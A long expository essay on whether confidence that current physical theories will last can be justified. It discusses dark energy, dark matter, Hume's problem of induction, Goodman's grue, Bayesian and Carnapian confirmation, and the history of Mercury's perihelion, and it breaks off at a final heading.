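# Can reasoning about unknown unknowns justify confidence that current physical theories will not be overturned?

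## What would it mean for current physics to be overturned?

Present-day physics rests on two fundamental theories. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curving of space and time by mass and energy. This curvature governs the motion of planets, light and galaxies. The Standard Model of particle physics, which physicists developed in the early 1970s, covers almost everything else. According to *The Standard Model*, an introduction by the European particle physics laboratory CERN, all matter consists of two types of elementary particles, quarks and leptons. The electromagnetic, strong and weak forces act between them. Each force acts through the exchange of other particles, such as the photon for electromagnetism.

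Both theories have an excellent record of prediction. Astronomy's *What is the Standard Model of particle physics* says the model has 17 fundamental particles and makes thousands of precise predictions. Collider experiments have tested many of these, and almost all of those were correct. General relativity correctly predicted the bending of starlight by the Sun and the gravitational waves first detected in 2015.

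Theories with good records have been replaced before, though. Newton's account of gravity had passed two centuries of tests when Einstein's replaced it, and nobody in Newton's day had conceived of anything like Einstein's. Whether current theories will be replaced in the same way, and whether anyone can reason about successors that nobody has imagined, depends a good deal on what "overturned" means. It also helps to separate surprises from the problems physicists already know about.

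### The gaps physicists admit

The Standard Model leaves out gravity. The quantum theory behind it is hard to fit into one framework with general relativity, and according to CERN, nobody has made the two mathematically compatible within the model. This has almost no effect on collider experiments, because gravity between single particles is too weak to notice, but it becomes important where a great deal of matter occupies a tiny space, as at the centre of a black hole.

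Physicists call the missing theory quantum gravity, and they do not agree on what it will look like. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Asked for the best candidate, 28.7% had no opinion, 18.9% chose string theory (which replaces point particles with extended objects) and 17.7% thought that gravity is not quantum. Anyone could answer the online questionnaire, so the figures are not an estimate of what all physicists think.

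Galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain, and most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter, which gives off no light. It makes up about 85% of the mass in the universe, but no experiment has detected it directly, as Penn State's *Experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) recounts. The closest that LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector holding ten tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground, has come is a single particle interaction that its researchers have great difficulty explaining. They put it at 2.6 sigma and do not claim to have seen dark matter. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what known processes would produce, and physicists require 5 before they announce a discovery.

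It is also unsettled whether the missing thing is matter. In a survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 53.4% of respondents chose some form of dark matter, 11.5% preferred a change to the law of gravity at the scale of galaxies, and 10.1% preferred an effect of quantum gravity.

Dark energy is the largest gap by quantity. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, although gravity between galaxies should slow it down. Dark energy is the name for whatever causes this. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) gives the standard breakdown of the universe's contents as 68.3% dark energy, 26.8% dark matter and 4.9% ordinary matter, which makes up stars, planets and people.

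The simplest candidate for dark energy is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy that belongs to empty space. It has fitted a wide range of observations for decades, but its size is a puzzle. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, note that a simple estimate from quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of the Standard Model, gives a value many powers of ten larger than the measured one.

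Dark energy may not be constant. Abbott and colleagues combined six years of Dark Energy Survey data with observations of the oldest light in the universe and galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). For a cosmological constant, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density is always exactly −1. In their best fit, the ratio changes over time and is now −0.82, give or take 0.05. The result as a whole differs from a cosmological constant by 3.0 sigma. When they left out one kind of data at a time, the difference ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma.

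That is a hint, and astronomers interpret such hints very differently. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh, who is "very convinced" by DESI's result. Schilling also quotes George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is more confident that the DESI team has misread its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke.

The Standard Model also has smaller gaps. It does not explain why so little antimatter survived the Big Bang, or why quarks and leptons come in three generations of very different mass. Sutter points out in *What is the Standard Model* that the model also lacks a mechanism that gives neutrinos, a very light kind of lepton, their masses.

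### Three senses of "overturned"

Physics will change when someone fills these gaps. Whether the change would overturn anything depends on what "overturn" means, and people use the word for at least three different events.

The most drastic is *failure inside the tested range*, in which a theory's predictions prove wrong under conditions where physicists had found them accurate. Clocks on navigation satellites run slightly faster than clocks on the ground, by an amount that relativity predicts, and engineers have relied on the calculation for decades. If the same clocks in the same orbits stopped matching the prediction tomorrow, relativity would have failed inside its tested range. Such a failure could occur because nature stopped behaving as it has so far, or because the earlier checks all shared a mistake that nobody noticed.

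The conditions under which a theory has been tested include the precision of the tests. If a prediction was checked to one part in a thousand and later proves wrong at one part in a million, the theory has met a *limit beyond the tested range*. This is the second sense of "overturned", in which a theory proves wrong under conditions not yet tested but stays accurate where it was tested. Neutrinos are a modest example. The Standard Model originally treated them as massless, and IFLScience describes how physicists had to correct this. Neutrinos do have mass, but so little that scientists were long unsure of it. The correction did not change any earlier predictions in which so small a mass makes no measurable difference.

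The third sense is a *replaced ontology*, in which a new theory keeps most of the old theory's predictions but changes its ontology, or account of what exists. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel worked out how strongly a surface such as glass reflects light. He took light to be a disturbance in the ether, an invisible medium that filled space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism later reproduced Fresnel's laws, but the interpretation changed from an ether to an electromagnetic field. The same entry cites the philosopher Mary Hesse, who argued in 1976 that a theory's answer to what the world is made of is the part most subject to radical change.

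How much a replaced ontology matters depends on what one wanted from the theory. An engineer can ignore the change, but it seriously threatens *scientific realism*, the view that the success of mature theories is good reason to think them at least approximately true, including what they imply about things we can't observe with the unaided senses, such as protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes realists as fallibilists, who accept that some of our best theories could turn out to be significantly mistaken. Many of them expect even the best theories to be false if taken strictly. "Mature" is a looser term, which can mean that the field is well established, or that the theory has lasted a long time or survived significant testing. Some antirealists, who oppose this view, believe only what a theory implies about observable things, so they didn't have to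 give up any belief when physicists abandoned the ether.

The dispute over dark energy shows how easily these senses are confused. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, distinguishes several claims within the phrase "evidence for dynamical dark energy". One is that the universe has not expanded as it would with a cosmological constant. Another is that a convenient two-number formula for dark energy fits the data better when its numbers differ from those for a cosmological constant. The strongest is that the universe contains a new, changing ingredient that obeys general relativity.

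DESI's data favour the claim about the formula, and through it the claim about the expansion. They do not establish that there is a new ingredient, because theorists can construct a modified theory of gravity that reproduces a given expansion history exactly without one. So if the hints hold up, general relativity may still be correct and the universe may contain a new ingredient, or general relativity may fail at cosmic distances, beyond the range where it has been tested. More precise measurements of the expansion cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but measurements of how matter clumps together could, at least in principle.

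### Known and unknown unknowns

Every gap on the list is a *known unknown*, an open question that physicists already know about. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made the contrasting phrase famous at a news conference on 12 February 2002, when he spoke of unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, applies both terms to research. Known unknowns are the sources of uncertainty that researchers are aware of and include in their analysis, and an unknown unknown is anything they have neither modelled nor otherwise anticipated. A question about physics as a whole needs a stricter definition, in which an *unknown unknown* is a possibility that affects the answer and that nobody has thought of.

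A possibility can be almost unknown without being an unknown unknown. In 1997 the cosmologist Joshua Frieman and a colleague planned a workshop on the idea that the universe needed some "missing energy" to make sense. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that only a few dozen people signed up at first. After the supernova observations of 1998, everyone wanted to attend. Dark energy surprised most physicists, but a few people had already been working on it.

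The two categories also overlap, because a known gap can have a solution that nobody has imagined. Several respondents to the survey by Afshordi and colleagues suspected this about dark energy, and one wrote that "we're missing some big piece of physics".

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Attempts to put numbers on such possibilities rely on *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. People often confuse the probability of a positive test given a disease with the probability of the disease given a positive test. Penn State makes the same mistake when it describes LUX-ZEPLIN's 2.6 sigma as a chance of about 0.5% that known backgrounds explain the event. A sigma level measures how often known backgrounds alone would produce something so unusual.

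Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that never misses a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have the disease. All 10 test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 10 of the 109 people who test positive are ill, which is about 9%, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) in the formula. If half the population had the disease, the same positive result would mean a 91% chance of illness. The chance is higher because the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the disease, is higher.

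Now let H be "this theory is true" and E "it has passed its tests". A clinic can count the healthy people who test positive, but nobody can do the equivalent for theories, because "not-H" covers every way the theory could be false, including rivals that no one has yet formulated, which philosophers call unconceived alternatives. These unknown unknowns are why precise-looking figures do not settle whether H is true. The strongest DESI result in Bamonti's account, 4.2 sigma, compares a cosmological constant with one particular formula for changing dark energy, and gives no probability for explanations outside that comparison. Bamonti reasonably warns, however, that every comparison of models uses a limited list, and that anyone who treated that alone as a reason for doubt would also have to reject every discovery of a new particle.

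Under Cromwell's rule, even possibilities off the list get a probability above zero, though the rule doesn't specify how far above. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by P(H). The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against ever assigning zero. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Hatfield extends it to measurements, which might always contain an unknown kind of flaw.

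### Can the unknown count in a theory's favour?

So far, unknown unknowns seem only to reduce confidence in current theories, since any probability given to an unlisted possibility leaves less for the theories on the list. Some people would rather not reason about such possibilities at all. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, calls it a fallacy to use them to promote a course of action, as when a writer suggested that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world in some way not yet thought of. In Crease's view, this turns a lack of evidence into a reason to act as though there were evidence. However, Crease's objection is about action, and a physicist who wonders whether the Standard Model will last is not recommending any.

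There are also arguments that run the other way, and draw confidence from what physicists have failed to find.

1. Physicists have searched for decades for a better theory and still have, as Sutter writes of the Standard Model, no widely agreed way to extend it, which suggests that few serious rivals exist.
2. The central theories of recent decades have stayed in place through more numerous and more exacting tests than their predecessors faced, so the upheavals of earlier centuries are a poor guide to the risk today.
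3. Whatever remains unknown can have only small effects under the conditions physicists have already tested, since larger ones would have shown up by now, and a method called effective field theory offers a way to calculate how small.

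## Can past success justify expecting a theory to keep working?

Engineers who correct satellite clocks with general relativity expect the theory to work tomorrow because it has worked so far. This is an *inductive inference*, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has for making such inferences. The difficulty of answering him is called the *problem of induction*.

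### Hume's argument

In the 1748 chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume uses the example of bread. The bread he ate nourished him, but that experience gave him direct information only about those loaves at that time. He asked why anyone should extend it "to future times, and to other objects". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a series of numbered premises. A shorter version follows.

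1. Someone who expects the next loaf to nourish assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity of nature.
2. An argument for the assumption must rest either on reasoning alone, as in mathematics, or on experience.
3. Reasoning alone can prove only what it would be a contradiction to deny. There is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. Anyone can imagine trees that flourish in December and decay in June.
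4. Experience shows only that nature has been uniform so far. To conclude that it will stay uniform, one has to assume that the future will resemble the past, which is the very point in question.
5. So there is no argument for the assumption, and without one nothing justifies the expectation about the next loaf.

Induction has worked so far, but step 4 already covers the objection that this success justifies relying on it. Hume accepted that people rely on induction in everyday life, as when they expect bread to nourish them. He wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied in the point", and he attributed such expectations to habit, a kind of natural instinct.

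Some philosophers reject step 5. They hold that a reliable method of reasoning can justify its conclusions even if nobody can show that the method is reliable. That may be right about justification, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the method is reliable when physicists apply it to their current theories.

Hume also admitted that he might have overlooked an argument for expecting the future to resemble the past, and that it would be "unpardonable arrogance" to conclude that none exists because he had failed to find one. He replied that infants and animals learn from experience too, so their expectation can't come from an intricate argument that philosophers have yet to discover. This is a reasonable point about what causes the expectation, but it doesn't rule out a good justification that nobody has thought of.

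### Later times and new conditions

Hume's phrase about "future times" and "other objects" covers two inferences, and their failures would have very different consequences for physics. The first is from the past to the future under the same conditions. If it fails, the theory has failed within its tested range. The second is from tested conditions to untested ones, such as those at the centre of a black hole, and its failure would reveal a limit beyond that range. Physicists could replace a theory's account of what exists without affecting either inference.

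People who worry about new physics mostly worry about untested conditions. They suspect that general relativity breaks down inside black holes or across cosmic distances, but hardly anyone suspects that it will stop working for satellites next year. Newton's theory shows why they are right to treat tested and untested conditions differently. *Don't choose theories* (Martins, 2017) points out that Newtonian mechanics and general relativity give almost identical predictions for many systems and very different ones for others. Someone in 1800 would have been right to expect Newton's law to go on predicting the tides as well as it had before, as it still does today, but wrong to expect it to hold wherever there is gravity.

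Hume's argument applies equally to the inference that established laws will hold in the future and the inference that they will hold under new conditions. But a person who accepts induction at all has better evidence for the first. Every day physicists see events turn out as the established laws predicted, whereas some attempts to extend laws to new conditions are well-known failures.

The distinction does require knowing which conditions matter. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton quotes Bertrand Russell's remark about a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken could reasonably have thought the last morning was like all the others, because it didn't know what had changed, perhaps that it had grown fat enough to eat. Physicists may likewise take a new case to lie inside the tested range because of an unknown unknown,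 a condition that matters but that they have overlooked.

### A law of gravity that changes

Even if nature is uniform, we still have to decide in which respects. A 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far but won't be on the next one. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is first observed before some future date and is green, or is not observed before then and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, and because the date has not arrived, they are also all grue. The rule "all observed cases have been like this, so all cases are" therefore supports the prediction that emeralds first observed after the date will be blue as well as it supports the prediction that they will be green.

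The same argument applies to gravity. In *Principle of induction* (1912), Russell gives the law of gravitation as an example of a uniformity with no exceptions as far as our experience extends. In Newton's version, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. Suppose a rival law is identical until 1 January 2040, after which the force falls with the cube of the distance and doubling the distance leaves an eighth. Every measurement made before 2040 that fits Newton's law fits the rival equally well.

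The rival can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue when observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would then define "green" as grue when observed before the date and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) leaves this reply as an exercise.

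Gravity can be redescribed in the same way. Write r for the distance in some fixed unit, and let s equal r until 2040 and r^1.5 from then on. In terms of s, the rival law needs no date, because force is always proportional to 1/s². Newton's law now needs one, because force is proportional to 1/s² until 2040 and to 1/s^(4/3) afterwards. The objection that rulers measure r and not s assumes that a ruler will go on measuring the same quantity after 2040, but the two descriptions differ on what counts as the same quantity.

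Nobody believes the 2040 law, but a rival that changes at some distance instead of on some date is a serious proposal. Gravity might follow the accepted law at every distance where anyone has checked it closely and a different law farther out. Some people favor a change of roughly this kind over dark matter. Einstein's theory differs from Newton's in a similar way. It agrees closely with Newton's law where gravity is weak and departs from it where gravity is strong.

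The philosopher John Foster, whom Henderson quotes, argues that a law restricted to some period is "inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times, and so explains the evidence less well. This is plausible for restrictions to certain dates, but much less so for restrictions to certain distances or energies, because physicists know of ordinary mechanisms that make a force behave differently at different scales. The weak force, for example, fades away beyond a tiny range because the particles that carry it are heavy. So even if Foster's argument succeeds, it supports expecting a theory to hold at later times far more than expecting it to hold under new conditions.

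### Four replies

The philosopher of science Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified, but he thought this did not matter because scientists don't use it. He argued that any principle justifying induction would itself need inductive support, which would require a further principle, and so on without end. In a passage reprinted in Sacramento State's *Popper's Deductivism*, he calls the difficulties of inductive logic "insurmountable". In his view, scientists guess at a law, deduce a prediction from it and try to prove the law wrong. If the prediction fails, deductive logic is enough to show that something in the guess or in the accompanying assumptions is false. If it succeeds, the theory has not become more probable. Popper says that theories cannot be verified but "they can be 'corroborated'", which means roughly that they have stood up to serious attempts to refute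 them.

In 2039 Newton's law and the 2040 law will have survived the same tests, but anyone planning a satellite's orbit for 2041 needs a reason to rely on one rather than the other. A record of past tests provides no such reason, so corroboration can provide one only if it is a form of induction. Norton credits the philosopher Wesley Salmon with showing that scientists who kept strictly to Popper's rules could not make predictions.

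Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who was Salmon's teacher, also accepted Hume's argument but offered a practical defence of reasoning from past experience. Suppose physicists want to know how often a certain kind of collision produces a certain particle. Reichenbach's rule is to use the share observed so far as the estimate and correct it as more results come in. If the share settles down in the long run, the estimate will eventually come close to the right value, and if it never settles, there is no right value to find. Reichenbach compared someone using this rule to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but does know that nothing else could.

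One weakness of Reichenbach's defence is that infinitely many other rules also converge on the right value in the end. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula, is one of them. After three successes in three trials, it gives an 80% chance of a fourth, while Reichenbach's rule gives 100%. The defence also sets no limit on how long convergence might take. And it concerns a long series of similar trials, so it doesn't help with conditions that nobody has tried.

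The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has extended this approach with a strategy that weights the available methods of prediction by their past success. It has been proved mathematically that, in the long run, this strategy does as well as the best of those methods, whatever happens. But the proof covers only methods that someone already has, and the best of these may still predict poorly.

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it was a mistake to look for a general rule of induction. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. A few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, and chemists conclude that all bismuth does. A few samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be foolish to conclude that all wax does. The two arguments have the same form, but samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name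 for many different mixtures. (Even the generalization about elements has exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.) Norton argues that local facts like these justify every good induction. If there is no universal rule of induction, nobody has to justify one, so Hume's problem of circularity does not arise.

Critics reply that this only makes the circle longer, because the fact about elements rests on earlier inductions, which rest on other facts. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, summarises Norton's answer that tracing these inductions back simply uncovers the history of science. *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) objects that Norton's local inductions must involve general principles to be any good, and that those principles bring back the old problem. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022)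 argues that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which facts cannot settle. Norton convincingly describes how scientists defend a particular claim within a mature science, but his account gives someone who doubts all the supporting facts at once no reason to accept them.

On Norton's account, a physicist who extends a theory to energies that nobody has reached needs a fact that justifies the extension, and such facts may be missing. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, cites Thomas Kelly's suggestion that the natural way to challenge Norton's theory is to look at cases where people seem to reason well without knowing any local facts.

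The fourth reply uses Bayes' rule. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a *prior*, its probability before the evidence comes in, and then updates it. Newton's law and the 2040 law make the same predictions until 2040, so each observation before then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. If a physicist today considers Newton's law a million times more probable, that ratio comes entirely from the priors.

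Bayesians thus still make Hume's assumption, but they make it in their priors, where it is at least visible. For instance, they often assume that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. Henderson describes this as a natural way to formalise the idea that the past resembles the future. The philosopher Colin Howson was content for Bayesian reasoning to depend on such assumptions. He held that, like logic, it shows what follows from one's assumptions but doesn't supply them.

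Other Bayesians hope to find priors that everyone should accept. One proposal, Solomonoff induction, treats theories as computer programs and gives a program of m bits the weight 2^(−m), so shorter programs count for more. If the date in the 2040 law takes 20 extra bits to write, the law gets about a millionth of the weight of Newton's. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Newton's law needs the extra bits in a language whose basic quantity is s instead of r. Solomonoff induction therefore does not settle the choice of priors, although Martins holds that it does.

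### Why a law can have no chance while its next prediction is nearly certain

The priors also decide what a long run of successes can show. Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, set out to calculate how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Rudolf Carnap was a German-born philosopher who hoped to make inductive reasoning as exact as deduction. In the simplest case, where each object either has a certain property or lacks it, suppose that someone has examined s objects, that all of them obey a law, and that the universe contains N such objects altogether. Carnap's method then gives:

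P(the law holds for all N objects) = (s + 1) / (N + 1)

P(the next object obeys the law) = (s + 1) / (s + 2)

The probability that the law holds depends on the size of the universe, N, and falls to zero as N grows without limit, whereas the formula for the next object doesn't involve N. The results after 1,000 successes and no failures are:

| What has to obey the law | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next object | 99.9% |
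| All of the next 10 | 99.0% |
| All of the next 1,000 | 50.0% |
| All of the next million | 0.1% |
| Every object in an infinite universe | 0 |

Carnap thought that giving a universal law zero probability was less alarming than it looked. An engineer explaining why a bridge will stand will cite laws of mechanics that are "very reliable". According to Carnap, the engineer is betting that this bridge will obey those laws, or perhaps that every bridge built in the next thousand years will, but not that the laws hold without exception everywhere in space and time. A person can therefore predict the next case directly from past observations without believing the law.

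A physicist can be almost certain that the next satellite clock will match general relativity and still doubt that the theory is true, or even give it no chance of being true. General relativity covers every place and time, so a single exception anywhere makes it false. The prediction about the clock covers only one case, which closely resembles millions of earlier ones.

The zero probability is less secure than the near-certainty. Carnap's method assigns it to any such law in an infinite universe before anyone has observed anything, which is what Cromwell's rule warns against. Popper also argued that universal laws have zero probability, and concluded that Bayesian methods could not confirm them. *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* challenges two of the three assumptions behind his main argument. His conclusion would also be a problem for his own theory, because his formula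 for measuring corroboration cannot be applied to laws whose probability is zero, as *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) shows.

Suppose instead that someone starts by giving the law a 1% chance of holding without exception, and applies Carnap's reasoning to the other 99%. If the law is exact, 1,000 successes in a row were certain. Otherwise, by Carnap's formula, their probability was 1 in 1,001. By Bayes' rule, the law's probability is now 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,001), or about 91%. The chance that the next object obeys the law is above 99.9% with either prior. So two people can nearly agree about the next prediction while one gives the law a probability of zero and the other 91%, and the 1,000 successes don't show which of them is right.

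Even the 91% figure depends on giving no initial probability to a law like the 2040 one. Such a law would have predicted the same 1,000 successes, so its probability would have grown by the same factor.

Carnap's figures for the next object also depend on it being the same sort of case as the others. His method treats all objects alike, so the centre of a black hole would count as one more place where gravity acts. Carnap did recognise that varied evidence is worth more than repetition. In one of his examples, 100 successes divided evenly between two kinds of object give a law, on his assumptions, more than four times as much support as 200 successes of which 198 are of one kind. This is a good reason to test general relativity on planets, light and colliding black holes as well as on many clocks. However, physicists can vary only the conditions that they can reach and have thought of varying.

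### The same doubt applies to past failures

Hume's argument undermines the case for expecting current physics to fail as much as the case for expecting it to last. Hume wrote that if there is any suspicion that the past is no guide to the future, "all experience becomes useless", and that includes the experience of watching theories fail. The pessimistic induction infers from the failure of past successful theories that present ones will probably fail, so it is also an inductive inference. Someone who rejects induction has to give up both the pessimistic induction and the expectation that satellite clocks will keep matching relativity, and is left with no view about whether present theories will fail or the clocks will keep matching.

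Goodman's riddle also applies to the inference from past failures to future ones. The known failures fit "all fundamental theories fail", but they also fit "fundamental theories older than the Standard Model fail, and all others last". To prefer the first description, one has to judge that old and new theories are alike in the ways that matter, and defenders of current physics dispute that.

The pessimistic induction expects past patterns to continue. It is a better argument than another one a pessimist could make, that a theory with such a long run of success must be due to fail. That argument relies on *counterinduction*, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Counterinduction can even be made to support itself, since it has usually failed in the past and so, by its own rule, should succeed next time.

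A sceptic can use the record of failed theories without trusting induction, by arguing that people who do trust it should, by their own standards, expect their theories to fail. This is a fair challenge, but those people can also point to the theories' successes, and the two records may not conflict. Newton's law of gravity belongs to both, since physicists had to replace it but it still predicts the tides.

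## What happened to theories that once seemed complete?

Isaac Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and for decades many astronomers doubted it. Ancient records showed that Jupiter had been speeding up for centuries while Saturn slowed down, and nobody could derive this from the law. *Genesis of general relativity* (Ni, 2016) calls this discrepancy the most serious of several such problems. Pierre-Simon Laplace solved it in 1784 by showing that the two planets pull each other ahead and back in a 929-year cycle.

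The Moon's orbit also seemed to contradict Newton's law of gravity. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated how fast the orbit's long axis should turn, got about half the observed speed, and announced that the law needed an extra term. Two years later he found that he had simplified the calculation too far, and that the law gave the right speed without the extra term.

Clairaut then helped produce one of the law's most famous successes. Edmond Halley had noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed nearly the same path, and concluded that they were one comet, which would return around the end of 1758. Clairaut and two colleagues worked out how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March.

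### The planet that was there

Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, gradually strayed from the path astronomers had calculated. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recalled that people had blamed the resistance of the ether, a large satellite or an unknown planet, and that some had even wondered whether gravity "could lose something of its rigour" so far from the Sun (translated in Berche and Medina, 2024, *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*).

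Le Verrier trusted the law, so when the known bodies could not account for the motion of Uranus, he inferred that an unknown body was pulling on it. He calculated the unknown body's position and published it in June 1846. According to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026), his French colleagues showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September, and that night Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

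### The planet that was not

Mercury's orbit also departed from Newtonian predictions. Under Newton's law, Mercury's *perihelion*, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, would stay fixed if there were no other planets, but their pull moves it slowly forward. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that this pull accounted for 527 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which was 38 fewer than the observations required. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work and raised the unexplained part to 43.

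According to a modern breakdown that Berche and Medina reproduce, Mercury's perihelion moves by about 5,600 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,026 of these and the other planets for 532, which leaves only 43.

Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed that there was extra mass inside Mercury's orbit. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, his fellow astronomers were delighted because they expected the unexplained motion to lead to a discovery. But *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) recounts that Le Verrier realised a single planet heavy enough to explain the motion would outshine Mercury, and that somebody should have noticed it during an eclipse. He therefore preferred a ring of small bodies.

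Then a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. At the eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported unknown objects near the Sun, but the positions they gave did not agree. Other astronomers concluded that both men had seen stars. In 1908, a camera that the Lick Observatory had built for the search recorded 300 stars during an eclipse, all of them already catalogued.

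Le Verrier's first worry was sound. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, so people could have seen it since antiquity.

### Adjusting the law

If there was no hidden planet, Newton's law of gravity might need a correction. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that the exponent in the inverse-square law was 2.00000016 instead of 2. An exponent slightly above 2 makes a planet's perihelion advance on each orbit by about π times the excess, in radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, and π × 0.00000016 × 415 is 0.00021 radians, or 43 arcseconds.

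Hall's exponent turns every orbit by the same extra angle per revolution, whatever the orbit's size. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,340 times per century, so its orbit would turn by about 140 extra arcseconds in that time. Astronomers knew the Moon's motion too well to accept that. *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021) lists force laws modelled on electromagnetism that others tried. In 1896 Hugo von Seeliger suggested clouds of dust around the Sun, and this explanation satisfied Newcomb that Newton's law could be saved.

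Albert Einstein found the answer while looking for a theory of gravity compatible with his work on space and time. He could test each attempt against Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that his draft theory gave only 18 of the missing arcseconds. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that he kept quiet about this result and went on working on the theory. They think this was perfectly rational, because 18 was disappointing but did not contradict the observations outright. On 18 November 1915 he told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new equations gave 43, compared with an observed figure of 45, give or take 5.

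In general relativity, the perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of:

6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e is a measure of how stretched the orbit is. The formula has no adjustable parameters. For Mercury it gives 0.0000005 radians per orbit, almost exactly what Hall had obtained by choosing his exponent. But unlike Hall's angle, this one shrinks as the orbit gets larger. For the Earth the formula gives 3.8 arcseconds per century, while Hall's exponent would give about 10.

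### Why two centuries of tests missed it

The size of Einstein's correction depends on the ratio GM/rc², where r is the distance from the Sun. GM/c² for the Sun is about 1.5 kilometres, and the Earth is 150 million kilometres away, so the ratio at the Earth's orbit is one part in 100 million. The Earth travels through 130 million arcseconds in a century, and multiplying that by three times the ratio gives the perihelion shift of 3.8 arcseconds above. The shift is even harder to detect because the Earth's orbit is nearly circular, which makes its closest point to the Sun difficult to locate.

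Mercury's orbit is smaller, faster and more stretched, but even there Newton's law is wrong by less than one part in 10 million. Ni points out that the discrepancy appeared when observations became accurate to about an arcsecond per century. In 1786 the best tables were still off by 53 minutes on when Mercury would cross the face of the Sun.

Newton's law was overturned in two of the three senses. It failed beyond the tested range, only at a precision nobody had reached, and its ontology changed from a force acting across space to the curvature of space and time. It did not fail inside the tested range. Einstein wrote to a colleague that Newton's theory came out of his equations as the first approximation, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds appeared in the second. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a theory *adequate* for a purpose if it predicts the relevant features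 at the required precision. Newton's theory is still adequate by that standard for eclipses and most spacecraft.

I think this classification is right, but it relies on hindsight, so one could object that it is too convenient. An astronomer in 1850 would have said that Newton's law had been tested best on the planets, and would have been surprised to hear that Mercury lay outside the tested range, because nobody then knew that the ratio GM/rc² mattered. Those who had wondered whether the law might change expected the change far from the Sun, but it was found in the orbit of Mercury, the closest planet.

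### Could anyone have told the two cases apart?

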